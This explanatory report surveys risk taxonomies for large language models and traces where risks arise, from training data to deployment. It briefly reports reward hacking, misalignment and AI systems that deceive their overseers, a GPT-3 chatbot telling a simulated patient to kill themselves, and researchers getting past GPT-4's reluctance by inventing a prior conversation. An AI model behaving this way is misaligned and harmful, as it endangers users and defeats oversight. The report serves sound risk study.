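# Risk taxonomies for large language models and the role of training data in each risk

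## How language models are trained, and what counts as a risk

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers build one by running a statistical learning procedure over trillions of words of existing writing, then adjust it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Researchers have sorted the ways these systems can hurt people into classifications called risk taxonomies. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), an early taxonomy from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes 21 risks under six headings, from discrimination to environmental damage.

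Researchers who classified the risks of language models also asked where each risk begins, since the answer suggests where a developer might intervene. A model can leak someone's home address because the address was in the text the developer collected, but a model that helps a fraudster write convincing letters may have nothing wrong with its data. Telling such cases apart takes some knowledge of how a model is trained on text and what happens to it afterwards.

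### What pretraining optimises

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The probability of a sequence equals the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. A model that predicts each token from the previous ones therefore also gives the probability of the whole sequence. The model outputs only probabilities. Separate software draws a token at random according to them, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

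Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the model learns these probabilities from a very large body of text. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, billions of numbers that start out random, so as to minimise one quantity:

loss = average of −log p(next token | previous tokens)

The loss is an average over every position in the training text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, that position adds nothing to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

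Suppose that a phrase occurs 100 times in the training text, followed 80 times by one word and 20 times by another. If the model gives the first word probability q and the second 1 − q, its average loss on the phrase is −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q). The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), or q = 0.8. The model therefore does best by reproducing the proportions in the text. Its loss is then about 0.50, compared with 0.69 if it gives each word probability 0.5 and 0.93 if it gives the more common word probability 0.99.

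Suppose "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is" is followed in the training data by "visible" 80 times and "invisible" 20 times. It is a myth that the wall is visible from the Moon, but the optimal probability for "visible" is still 0.8, because the formula has no term for whether a statement is true. Likewise, if "The nurse said that" is followed by "she" 80 times and "he" 20 times, the optimal probability for "she" is 0.8, whatever one thinks of the assumption about nurses. More generally, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues call the underlying statistical methods "not well-positioned to distinguish between factually correct and incorrect information".

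That description of the objective is correct, but a model can still do more than repeat the majority view. Its prediction depends on all the preceding text, so it can learn that "visible" is likely on a trivia page and "invisible" in an astronomy textbook. It has then learned both the myth and the correction, and which one a user sees depends partly on the wording of the question and the later stages of training. The 80 and the 20 are also proportions in the training set, not in the web or the world, and whoever assembles the set can change them.

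### From web crawl to training set

Few developers show how they do this, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published the data, code and intermediate versions for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). These models are small by current commercial standards, and the largest companies may well do some things differently, but the training stages are the usual ones.

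The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, running up to the end of 2024. Automatic filters removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages that a language classifier did not recognise as English. This left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated boilerplate reduced the number to 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original documents.

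Ettinger and colleagues next trained a small classifier to score each page for quality, using four collections as examples of good writing. One holds plain-language explanations from an online forum, and the other three consist largely of chatbot conversations or chatbot-written answers. "Quality" therefore means, in part, resemblance to the output of earlier chatbots. The team sorted the pages into 480 groups by topic and quality score.

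To decide how much of each source and topic to use, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different blend. They fitted a statistical model that predicts test performance from the blend, and then searched for the blend with the best predicted average, with a limit of roughly four to seven repetitions of any one part. The tests included mathematics and code, and the effect is easy to see in the final mix:

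| Source | Share of the cleaned pool | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers with formulas | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The pool held 9.3 trillion tokens and the mix 5.9 trillion. The mix tripled the number of code tokens through repetition and left out nearly half of the web text. Wikipedia accounts for about one token in 2,400.

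To find personal information in the PDFs, the team had a language model check each document for identity numbers, login details or facts that link a person to, say, a medical condition. They then decided what to remove based on whether people normally publish that type of document, so they kept conference papers that list their authors' employers but removed bank statements with the same details. This step removed 4.9% of the PDFs left after earlier filtering.

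Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or write more questions, as if continuing a page of exam exercises.

### Shaping the answers

Many developers now add a stage, called mid-training, before they teach the model to converse. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as extra training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture, with progressively smaller updates to the model, to improve skills such as mathematics and reasoning. For Olmo 3, this stage covered 100 billion tokens, and the team deliberately included instructions with answers and written-out chains of reasoning. A modern base model may therefore have already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, which makes pretraining harder to separate from later stages. Anyone tracing a behaviour to web text or fine-tuning also needs to consider mid-training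 as a possible source.

Fine-tuning uses examples of the behaviour the developer wants, typically a request paired with a good response. The loss is usually the same as before, but the model now learns to match hand-picked responses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an experiment that followed most of the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million examples. About 302,000 came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and ChatGPT, and a large share of the rest were mathematics problems.

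The next stage uses preference data, in which each item holds one request, two answers and a label showing which answer is better. The same experiment used 150,000 of these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, measured against the model before this stage. At Anthropic, the developer of Claude, crowd workers engaged through data work platforms make some of these choices, while other developers use a second model as the judge. Unlike pretraining, which pulls the model towards what people wrote, preference training pulls it towards what the judge liked, including anything the judge liked for bad reasons.

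The last stage of many current training recipes is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. For mathematics and code, a program can assign the score by checking the final answer or running tests. In these cases the developer supplies the problems and the checker, and the model generates the text it learns from, so a carelessly written checker can do as much harm as a bad training document.

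The later stages of training use a small fraction of the computing that pretraining does. Ettinger and colleagues attribute more than 90% of the computing for Olmo 3 to the base model. Yet the later stages largely determine how the model treats users.

### What deployment adds

Deployment puts the finished model into a product with standing instructions (the system prompt), tools, filters and an interface. These can change the model's behaviour without changing its parameters. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while vetted organisations can get Mythos with looser safeguards. Anthropic's testers also found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the company's own chat site, where the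 system prompt contains safety instructions.

Some products also use retrieval, looking up documents while answering and giving them to the model along with the question. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2022 that an outside store of documents is easier to update than the model. But retrieved documents can also be a second source of bad text. If a chatbot repeats a false claim from a page it has just fetched, cleaning the training data would not have prevented the error.

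The product's operator writes the instructions and picks the tools and document stores, and the user supplies the question. Companies then train later models on some of what users type.

### What training sets contain now

The training data for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, extends far beyond web pages. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, over a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The text comes from Common Crawl, OpenAI's own web crawler, private data from partners, conversations in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex (unless users opt out), and material that OpenAI and its contractors created. Experienced professionals helped create some of that material by reproducing tasks from their own work.

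Developers now commonly train models on synthetic text, meaning text that a model wrote. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources, along with unnamed internal and outside models, and lists reasoning, coding and safety among the purposes. It does not say what share of the training data is synthetic or what share comes from any other source. The Olmo 3 team kept structured question-and-answer data out of the first stage of training, partly because even synthetic generation could not produce enough of it to matter at that scale. Web text gathered up to the end of 2024 will still include pages that people wrote with chatbots.

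In the form's field for the most relevant domain names crawled, OpenAI lists categories such as "academic" and "legal and government resources" and names no site. An outsider cannot tell whether a particular newspaper or forum is in the training data, or in what proportion. Other companies are no more precise. Google (2026), in its summary for Gemini, describes the languages in its data as "representative of the internet in general", and Anthropic describes its data as a "proprietary mix" of public web text, other datasets and synthetic data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) graded such summaries for transparency and usefulness. On the project's web page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab counts 80 summaries, criticizes vague and incomplete answers, and lists a further 46 models for which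 the researchers found no summary.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, based on their main models of mid-2025. The average score was about 41 out of 100. On the five indicators about the properties of the training data (its size, languages and subject areas, outside access, and whether others could replicate it), the average was 15%, and eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored zero. Only IBM named the sources it licenses. Google's answer on how it obtains data, which began "We acquire data using most of these industry methods", scored zero (Stanford CRFM, *Google Transparency Report*).

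Wan and colleagues also report that the average total fell from 58 the year before. The drop may partly reflect changes to the indicators, since they replaced or revised all but nine and made several stricter. The low average itself is harder to dismiss. Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to disclose little, but IBM met every indicator on data, so companies can disclose this information if they want to. For the models that most people use, outsiders who want to connect a harm to particular training text therefore usually have to work from open models such as Olmo 3 or from the model's behaviour.

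### Hazard, risk and harm

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk. A hazard is something that could cause damage. Harm is the damage itself, to a person, a group or a society. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. For example, a person's home address in a training set is a hazard. If a stalker gets the address from a chatbot and goes to the person's home, that is a harm. The risk depends on how readily the model gives out the address, how many people try to get it, and what they do with it.

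The distinction matters when interpreting evidence. A count of addresses in a training set measures a hazard, and a test in which researchers prompt a model to reproduce them shows that the hazard can lead to exposure. Neither is enough to estimate the size of the risk without some knowledge of real users. Writers on language models often use these terms loosely. For example, the DeepMind taxonomy has one area named "Information Hazards" and another named "Misinformation Harms", but refers to the entries in both as risks.

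Following Solon Barocas and Hanna Wallach, researchers distinguish two kinds of harm to social groups. Representational harm occurs when text demeans a group, stereotypes its members or leaves them out. Allocational harm is the unfair withholding of resources or opportunities, such as jobs, loans or medical care. A chatbot that writes a degrading joke about an ethnic group does representational harm as soon as someone reads it. Allocational harm also requires a decision, such as a bank denying loans to applicants from that group because the same model ranked them lower. Those applicants are harmed even if they never see the model's output.

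## How researchers group the harms into risk areas

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathered 74 documents that classify the risks of AI. The most cited is the taxonomy that DeepMind researchers published in 2021, which had 1,106 citations by November 2025. Later groups reused its headings, and Slattery and colleagues based their own classification on its 2022 revision.

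### The DeepMind classification

DeepMind's researchers began the work in autumn 2020 and finished it in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. They held "horizon-scanning" workshops, where DeepMind researchers from several disciplines listed known problems and tried to foresee new ones. They then read widely to fill the gaps, including work in computer science and gender studies, policy papers and news articles. Weidinger and colleagues describe this process in the 2022 version, which they presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. In both versions, they list wider participation as work still to do.

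The 2021 report explains how the harms in each of its six areas come about. It also separates risks that researchers had already observed from those the team only anticipated.

| Risk area | Mechanism | Observed by 2021 | Anticipated in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model accurately reflects natural speech, including the unjust and toxic speech in its training data | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; lower performance for some languages and groups | None |
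| Information hazards | The model outputs private or safety-critical information that is in the training data or that it can infer from them | Leaking private information | Correctly inferring private information; leaking or inferring other sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | The model gives high probability to false, misleading, nonsensical or poor-quality information | Spreading false information; material harm from it, for example in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal acts | None |
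| Malicious uses | People intentionally use the model to cause harm | None | Cheaper disinformation; fraud, scams and manipulation; code for cyberattacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Applications such as chatbots engage the user in conversation | Stereotypes in an assistant's implied gender or ethnicity | Overreliance on systems that seem human; exploiting users' trust to get private information |
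| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications built on the model benefit some groups more than others | Environmental harm from running models; unequal access to benefits | Inequality and worse jobs; undermining creative economies |

"Exclusionary norms" are assumptions that leave people out, as when a model defines a family as a married man and woman with children. Weidinger and colleagues illustrate lower performance with a hypothetical user who asks in Czech whether dolphins are fish or mammals. The model replies that it does not know, but answers the same question correctly in English.

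The mechanism behind the harm differs between areas. In the first three, it is the model's output, which is mostly attributed to the training text. For malicious uses it is somebody's intention, for human-computer interaction it is the conversational format, and for the last area it is the uneven spread of benefits. One event can easily involve several of these. A voice assistant with a submissive female persona, for example, falls under human-computer interaction because the persona is a product design choice, but it does the kind of stereotyping harm that the first area covers.

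Some risks also fit poorly with the mechanism of their own area. If a model answers poorly in Javanese, which more than 80 million people speak, the likely cause is a shortage of Javanese training text, not that the model accurately reflects unjust speech. Likewise, the electricity a data centre uses has little to do with which groups benefit from the model's output. The areas are better read as convenient groupings of topics than as six separate causes.

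### What "observed" meant

Weidinger and colleagues define an observed risk as one with existing evidence in language models, and an anticipated risk as one likely enough to merit attention. Their 2021 report lists 11 observed risks and 10 anticipated ones. A risk could count as observed if the evidence showed a hazard, even without a documented case of harm. For the risk that false medical information causes material harm, the evidence came from medical practitioners who tested a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3. Posing as a patient, they asked whether they should kill themselves, and the chatbot replied "I think you should". For the risk that a model leads users to unethical acts, the evidence was that GPT-3 did badly at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of behaviour.

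In the 2022 version, the team renamed two areas "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion" and "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms". They merged advice to act unethically into the entry on material harm, and gave manipulation through human-like conversation its own entry. The text still gives the total as 21, but the headings list 20, of which 10 are observed.

Disinformation moved from anticipated to observed, partly because of an experiment in which readers could not tell model-written fake news from human-written fake news. The 2021 report had already cited that experiment, so the move reflected at least partly a change in judgement. Unequal access to the technology's benefits moved from observed to anticipated, with no reason given.

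These labels are now years out of date. For instance, both versions list help with cyberattacks as an anticipated risk, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign.

Weidinger and colleagues restricted the 2021 report to the risks of operating a text model. They excluded the working conditions of people who label training data, systems that combine language with vision or robotics, and any danger that depended on abilities several years away. They referred readers to other work for the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. These exclusions were a reasonable way to limit a long report in 2021, but they meant the scheme did not cover a model acting against its developers' intentions.

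### What the MIT repository added

Slattery and colleagues, a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland, wanted a classification that could accommodate all the existing ones. They found 74 documents by searching academic databases, following citations and asking experts for suggestions. They then extracted 1,725 risks from these documents, keeping the original wording.

Slattery and colleagues then used best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers try to sort every item into an existing classification. They look for common themes among the items that do not fit, revise the categories and sort again until everything relevant has a place. Slattery and colleagues started from the 2022 version of DeepMind's taxonomy because it was among the broadest and most cited. The risks that most often failed to fit concerned the safety and failures of AI systems, attacks on those systems,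 and competition between developers or failures of governance.

After several rounds, the team sorted 1,506 risks (87%) into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The other 219 lacked detail or did not meet the team's definition of a risk. In the table below, italics mark the 11 subdomains for which Slattery and colleagues found no match in the 2022 DeepMind paper.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
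|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; *security vulnerabilities and attacks* | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; *pollution of the information ecosystem* | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and manipulation | 16% | 73% |
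| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; *loss of human agency* | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power and benefits; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; *competitive dynamics*; *governance failure*; environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | *Goals in conflict with human goals*; *dangerous capabilities*; *lack of capability or robustness*; *lack of transparency*; *AI welfare and rights*; *multi-agent risks* | 26% | 78% |

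The main addition is an entirely new seventh domain, AI system safety, which contains more than a quarter of the sorted risks. It includes misalignment, where a system acts against the goals of its designers or users. Misalignment can result from reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what the developers wanted. The domain also covers abilities that malicious people could use to do great damage, such as deception or weapons design, and risks from AI systems that interact with one another.

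The domain is also partly a catch-all. It includes both programs that fail on unusual input and programs that deceive their overseers, though these call for very different responses. It also includes AI welfare, the concern that people might mistreat an AI system capable of suffering.

The 1,725 risks are entries in documents, so privacy counts again each time another author lists it, and a broad category and its subcategories can each count separately. Three of the 74 documents are DeepMind's own taxonomies, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, so the team tested and revised the starting scheme partly on material from the people who wrote that scheme. A heading may also appear in many documents because later authors copied it.

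On average, the documents covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and those that Slattery and colleagues could code ranged from 1 to 20. Only 3% mentioned AI welfare and 7% mentioned multi-agent risks. A company using a single published list as its checklist would therefore probably miss many risks. But low coverage does not show that the typical list is poor, because the 24 subdomains combine the concerns of dozens of groups, and few lists written for a particular purpose could be expected to cover them all. For example, a report devoted entirely to multi-agent risks covered only one subdomain.

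Slattery and colleagues also classified the risks by cause, because headings such as "misinformation" do not specify who or what causes the harm, or when it occurs.

### Lists made for other jobs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use these systems. It lists 12 risks without grouping them. Several are familiar, such as data privacy and environmental impacts. Others reflect an organisation's practical concerns, such as "value chain and component integration", which covers data, models and software that a company gets from others. NIST calls confidently stated false content "confabulation", and separately lists "human-AI configuration", which includes overreliance and emotional entanglement.

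Test makers need categories they can turn into prompts and score. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, uses 12 hazards in AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots that it released in December 2024. The hazards are physical, such as violent crime and suicide; non-physical, such as defamation and breaches of privacy; or dependent on context, such as specialised advice on health or law. Because AILuminate scores individual responses, it does not cover harms such as job losses or gradually increasing dependence on a chatbot.

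Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Do-Not-Answer*, kept five of the six areas in the 2021 DeepMind scheme and dropped the one on automation, access and the environment. They divided the five into 12 types of harm and produced 939 prompts that, in their view, a responsible model should not simply follow. More than half concern information hazards (248) or malicious uses (243). GPT-4 generated the prompts but was reluctant to write harmful ones, so the researchers invented an earlier conversation in which it appeared to have already set out the risk categories and given examples.

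Even this close adaptation moved one harm to a different risk area. In the 2021 DeepMind report, leading a user to an unethical act is a misinformation harm, because the user may have started with no bad intention. Wang and colleagues put it under malicious uses, where their prompts include requests about how to bully or harass someone online. A person who asks that usually has a bad intention. Two studies that report results for "misinformation" may therefore have measured different behaviour.

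The International AI Safety Report 2026, written for policymakers by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has only three broad groups. They are malicious use, where someone means harm; malfunctions, where the system fails; and systemic risks, where the damage comes from widespread use. Malfunctions include both unreliable answers and loss of control over AI. Because the report concentrates on emerging risks, it no longer has the separate sections on bias and privacy that were in the 2025 edition.

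*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023) keeps a list of harm areas but adds three layers at which each harm can be tested. The capability layer covers what the system produces, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic layer covers its effects on institutions, the economy or the environment. The researchers reviewed existing safety tests and found that most covered only the capability layer. The added layers address a weakness in the 2021 scheme, which could label a risk "observed" from model output alone.

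Slattery and colleagues matched several of these lists to their 24 subdomains. The 2023 DeepMind paper covers 15, the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers 11, the NIST profile covers 10, and an early version of the MLCommons benchmark covers 6. Coverage differs largely because the lists have different purposes. For example, a benchmark that tests a chatbot's replies doesn't need to include environmental harm.

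### One wrong dose in four schemes

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller to give a small child. The chatbot confidently states a dose several times too high. The parent gives the child that dose, and the child becomes ill.

| Scheme | Best-fitting category | Another category that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Misinformation harms: material harm from false information | Human-computer interaction harms: overreliance |
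| Slattery and colleagues, 2026 | Misinformation: false or misleading information | AI system safety: lack of capability or robustness |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Misinformation harms: medical, legal or financial advice | None needed, since the request itself decides the category |
| NIST, 2024 | Confabulation | Human-AI configuration |

All four schemes cover false information, but they differ in how they describe what exactly went wrong. The 2021 report gives wrong medical dosages as an example of false information.

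Under NIST's scheme, the answer is a confabulation because it is false. Wang and colleagues treat the question itself as risky. They count a reply as safe if the model refuses, disputes the premise or gives general advice with suitable disclaimers, and they generally count a direct answer as harmful. A chatbot that gave the correct dose with no warning could therefore fail their test, although it would have caused no misinformation harm under the DeepMind scheme. OpenAI's later test, *HealthBench* (2025), treats medical questions differently. Physicians wrote the criteria for grading answers, and a model loses marks for leaving out information the user needs.

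The MIT scheme has the most categories that could fit the case. "False or misleading information" is the natural choice, because Slattery and colleagues mention misleading information about medical drugs there. But their entry on robustness covers systems that fail in critical applications, and their entry on overreliance mentions inappropriate use of AI in a medical emergency. Even the entry on toxic content could apply, since it includes unsafe material and advice. The International AI Safety Report would classify the same event as a malfunction, alongside loss of control.

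Small changes to the story can change its category again. If the chatbot gives the right dose in English and the wrong one in Czech, the problem is unequal performance, which falls under discrimination in both the DeepMind and MIT schemes. If the parent had asked for a dose that would injure the child, it would be misuse. The category doesn't depend on whether the wrong number came from a web page in the pretraining data, a bad fine-tuning example or a document that the chatbot had just looked up. But a developer would need to know the source to prevent the next case.

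### Overlap, gaps and agreement

A classification can have overlapping categories if its users know how to handle the overlap. Slattery and colleagues say their domains are not mutually exclusive, since AI-generated disinformation, for example, belongs to both misinformation and misuse. But they assign each risk only to its most relevant category, so the percentages add up to 100 but hide the overlap.

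The average of 8 subdomains may be somewhat too low, because a document can discuss a risk without being credited for it. NIST's entry on information security covers both hackers who use AI and attacks on AI systems, which are separate subdomains in the MIT scheme. Slattery and colleagues credit the NIST profile with only the first, probably because they could assign each entry to only one subdomain. The DeepMind paper discusses growing distrust in shared information, but as a consequence of misinformation rather than a separate risk, so they do not credit it with covering the "information ecosystem".

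The search left other gaps because the team excluded documents that were not in English or that covered only one sector, such as medicine, or one type of risk. They also did not record how likely or severe each risk is. Misinformation has the smallest share of the sorted risks, at 5%, but this reflects how often authors listed it and how finely they divided it, not how serious a problem it is.

The more basic uncertainty is whether two people would sort the same risk the same way. A single reviewer coded each risk in the MIT database and discussed it with the team where that seemed relevant. In an earlier trial, two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 records, but they were deciding which documents to consider for the review, so the trial did not test whether people can tell a robustness failure from misinformation.

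Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have run no formal validation study, and suggest one with coders from outside the team. Such a study would give several people the same descriptions of new risks and compare the categories they choose. Because some matches happen by luck, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

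A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The chance level can be estimated from the shares in the MIT table. If two people assigned domains at random in those proportions, the probability that both would choose system safety is 0.26 × 0.26, or about 0.07. Adding the equivalent probabilities for the other domains gives about a 0.17 probability of agreeing by chance. If the two people actually agreed on 70% of the risks, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or about 0.64.

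Many researchers would consider that level of agreement respectable, but the two coders would still disagree on 30% of cases. Agreement on the 24 subdomains could not be higher, since people who choose the same domain may still pick different subdomains within it. Until someone runs the test, differences in how many "misinformation" incidents two organisations have recorded may partly reflect differences in how their coders classify incidents.

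## Which risks begin in data collection and which in deployment

In the wrong-dose example, the harm happens when the parent gives the child the medicine, but its cause may have arisen years earlier or only seconds earlier. Classifications of AI risk often assign a single time to both the harm and its cause.

The harm from a language model usually occurs at a later stage than its cause. A stereotype in the training data, for example, normally harms the people it demeans only after release, when a chatbot repeats it or an employer relies on a score that reflects it. Harm to the people who label disturbing text is an exception, since both it and its cause come before release.

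### Six points of origin

Weidinger and colleagues discussed causes near the end of their 2021 report, where they list six points at which risks can arise.

The first point of origin on their list is the curation and selection of training data. A model trained on prejudiced, toxic or sensitive text gives such text high probability, so this point accounts for much of the discrimination area and part of the privacy area. Leaks of private information have a second point of origin, the robustness of the model. In principle the developer should have removed the private data, but training methods can also make leaks less likely. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much any one training example can influence the model.

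Misinformation comes largely from how a model is structured and trained. Weidinger and colleagues argue that it is simpler to build a model that mirrors associations in language than one that represents whether statements are true. Correcting every error in the training text would help but not be enough, because a model can still join fragments of true sentences into a false one.

Environmental harm comes from the computation used to train and run the model. The developer's choices about data, model size and training method affect the amount of computation, and so does the number of people who later use the product.

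Risks from malicious use begin when somebody intentionally uses the model to cause harm. Weidinger and colleagues suggest asking whether an application would do harm even if the model were highly accurate, as some surveillance tools would. If so, better training data could make the harm worse.

The accessibility of applications built on a model affects who benefits from it. A developer that trains mainly on English makes it easier for other companies to build good products for English speakers. Price and access to the model also matter, and they have little to do with the training text.

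Only one of the six points is strictly about collected text, although the choice of data also affects several of the others. The list omits human-computer interaction harms, which, according to the report's abstract, come partly from training objectives and partly from product design. It also includes fine-tuning only as a remedy, not as a possible source of new problems. This omission matters more now than it did in 2021, because later training largely determines how a chatbot responds to users.

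Weidinger and colleagues warn that the origin of a risk does not directly show which remedy is best. Several measures may reduce the same risk, and one applied later may be more practical than removing the cause. For example, a developer that finds home addresses in its training set could delete them and retrain the model, which is expensive. Blocking addresses in the output costs less but leaves them in the model. A remedy can also create another problem. Weidinger and colleagues cite studies in which methods for reducing toxic language biased models against marginalised groups.

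The report excludes annotators' working conditions and other harms of training, such as abuses in the hardware supply chain, and only briefly mentions the energy used in training. A reader who relied on the six points alone could easily conclude that training data harms people only through what the model later writes.

### What the timing figures count

Alongside their seven domains, Slattery and colleagues created a Causal Taxonomy, adapted from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It classifies each risk by three factors: who or what causes it (a human, an AI system or other), whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. They count a product as deployed once end users, and not just developers, are using it.

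The team could apply these categories to 1,480 of the 1,725 risks in their database. They attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans, and classed 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The most common combination, at 18%, was a human intentionally causing harm after deployment.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, also uses these categories. Its *MIT* page counts 988 incidents, 22 of them labelled pre-deployment.

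| Timing | Share of risks listed in documents | Share of reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 13% | 2% |
| After deployment | 62% | 97% |
| Both, or not specified | 25% | 1% |

MIT's own tracker applies the categories to the same database. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Classification Overview* and its newer *Incident overview* both put the pre-deployment share at 2%.

The pre-deployment shares, 13% of AI risk and 2% of actual harm, do not measure how much of either is caused by data. Suppose that a database contains 100 incidents, and in each one a chatbot repeats a prejudiced claim that it learned in pretraining. The training data is a cause of all 100. But every harm occurred after release, so a coder who follows the MIT definition could reasonably mark them all as post-deployment, which would make the pre-deployment share zero.

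In the DeepMind taxonomies, Weidinger and colleagues attribute discrimination largely to the choice of training text, but Slattery and colleagues coded none of the risks in the 2021 or 2022 version as pre-deployment. This seems to be because Slattery and colleagues recorded the stage at which a document presented each risk as occurring, and both versions are about models in use.

The definition is also ambiguous. Slattery and colleagues give "vulnerabilities in the model due to coding errors" as an example of a pre-deployment risk, although an attacker would normally exploit such a flaw after release. The label in that example refers to when the cause arose. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* likewise describes the causal categories as covering the stage that "the harm stems from". A biased answer could therefore go under either heading, depending on whether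 the person classifying it considers when the cause arose or when the harm occurs.

Information about data can end up under another factor. Slattery and colleagues give "choosing poor training data" as an example of a human cause and an AI system generating harmful content as an example of an AI cause. A prejudiced answer that results from a badly chosen training set fits both. The database attributes 699 of the 988 incidents to AI and 281 to humans, but these counts don't show how many of the 699 began with someone's choice of data.

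The 13% also measures only how often authors listed such risks, not how likely or severe they are. Slattery and colleagues think the small share may deserve attention, because concentrating on deployed systems could hide threats from development itself. Their concern about what researchers write about is reasonable, but it is not evidence of how often harm begins in the data.

The 2% figure depends on what people notice and report. Reporting to the AI Incident Database is voluntary, and most people who report incidents can see what the system did but not its training data. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared incidents from three public databases with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies that provided or deployed the systems reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. A slight bias spread over thousands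 of job applications may never be reported, because no single applicant can see it.

The incidents also involve systems other than language models. According to the MIT tracker, the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. A rise in video fraud would lower the pre-deployment share even if the harms from text data stayed the same.

A language model assigns the tracker's categories, which adds some uncertainty, though probably less than the unclear definition does. In the June 2026 pilot, two experts labelled 10 incidents, discussed their disagreements and agreed on an answer for each. All eight models tested matched those answers on the causal categories more often than the experts' original labels had matched each other. But ten incidents are very few for checking a rare label. If 2% of incidents are pre-deployment, a random sample of ten would contain none about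 80% of the time. The MIT team instead chose incidents to cover all seven domains, but the sample may still have contained few or no pre-deployment cases.

### Classifications arranged by stage

*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM scheme that groups risks "based on where the risk originates". Its four categories are input, inference (running the trained model), output and non-technical risks.

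The online version of IBM's *AI risk atlas* lists data bias and data poisoning under training and tuning, prompt injection (slipping instructions into the text a model reads) under inference, and hallucination and toxic output under output. A hallucination appears in the output, but its cause must lie earlier, perhaps in the training text, the training objective or the question. The atlas also sometimes lists a cause and its effect as separate risks, such as "personal information in data" as an input risk and "revealing personal information" as an output risk.

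The arrangement makes more sense given who uses the atlas. Bagehorn and colleagues report that it serves as a starting point for discussions with companies that are considering AI. A bank that buys a finished model cannot clean its pretraining data, but it can check the model's answers for false statements. Listing hallucination under output is therefore useful to the bank, even though the heading doesn't explain why the model hallucinates.

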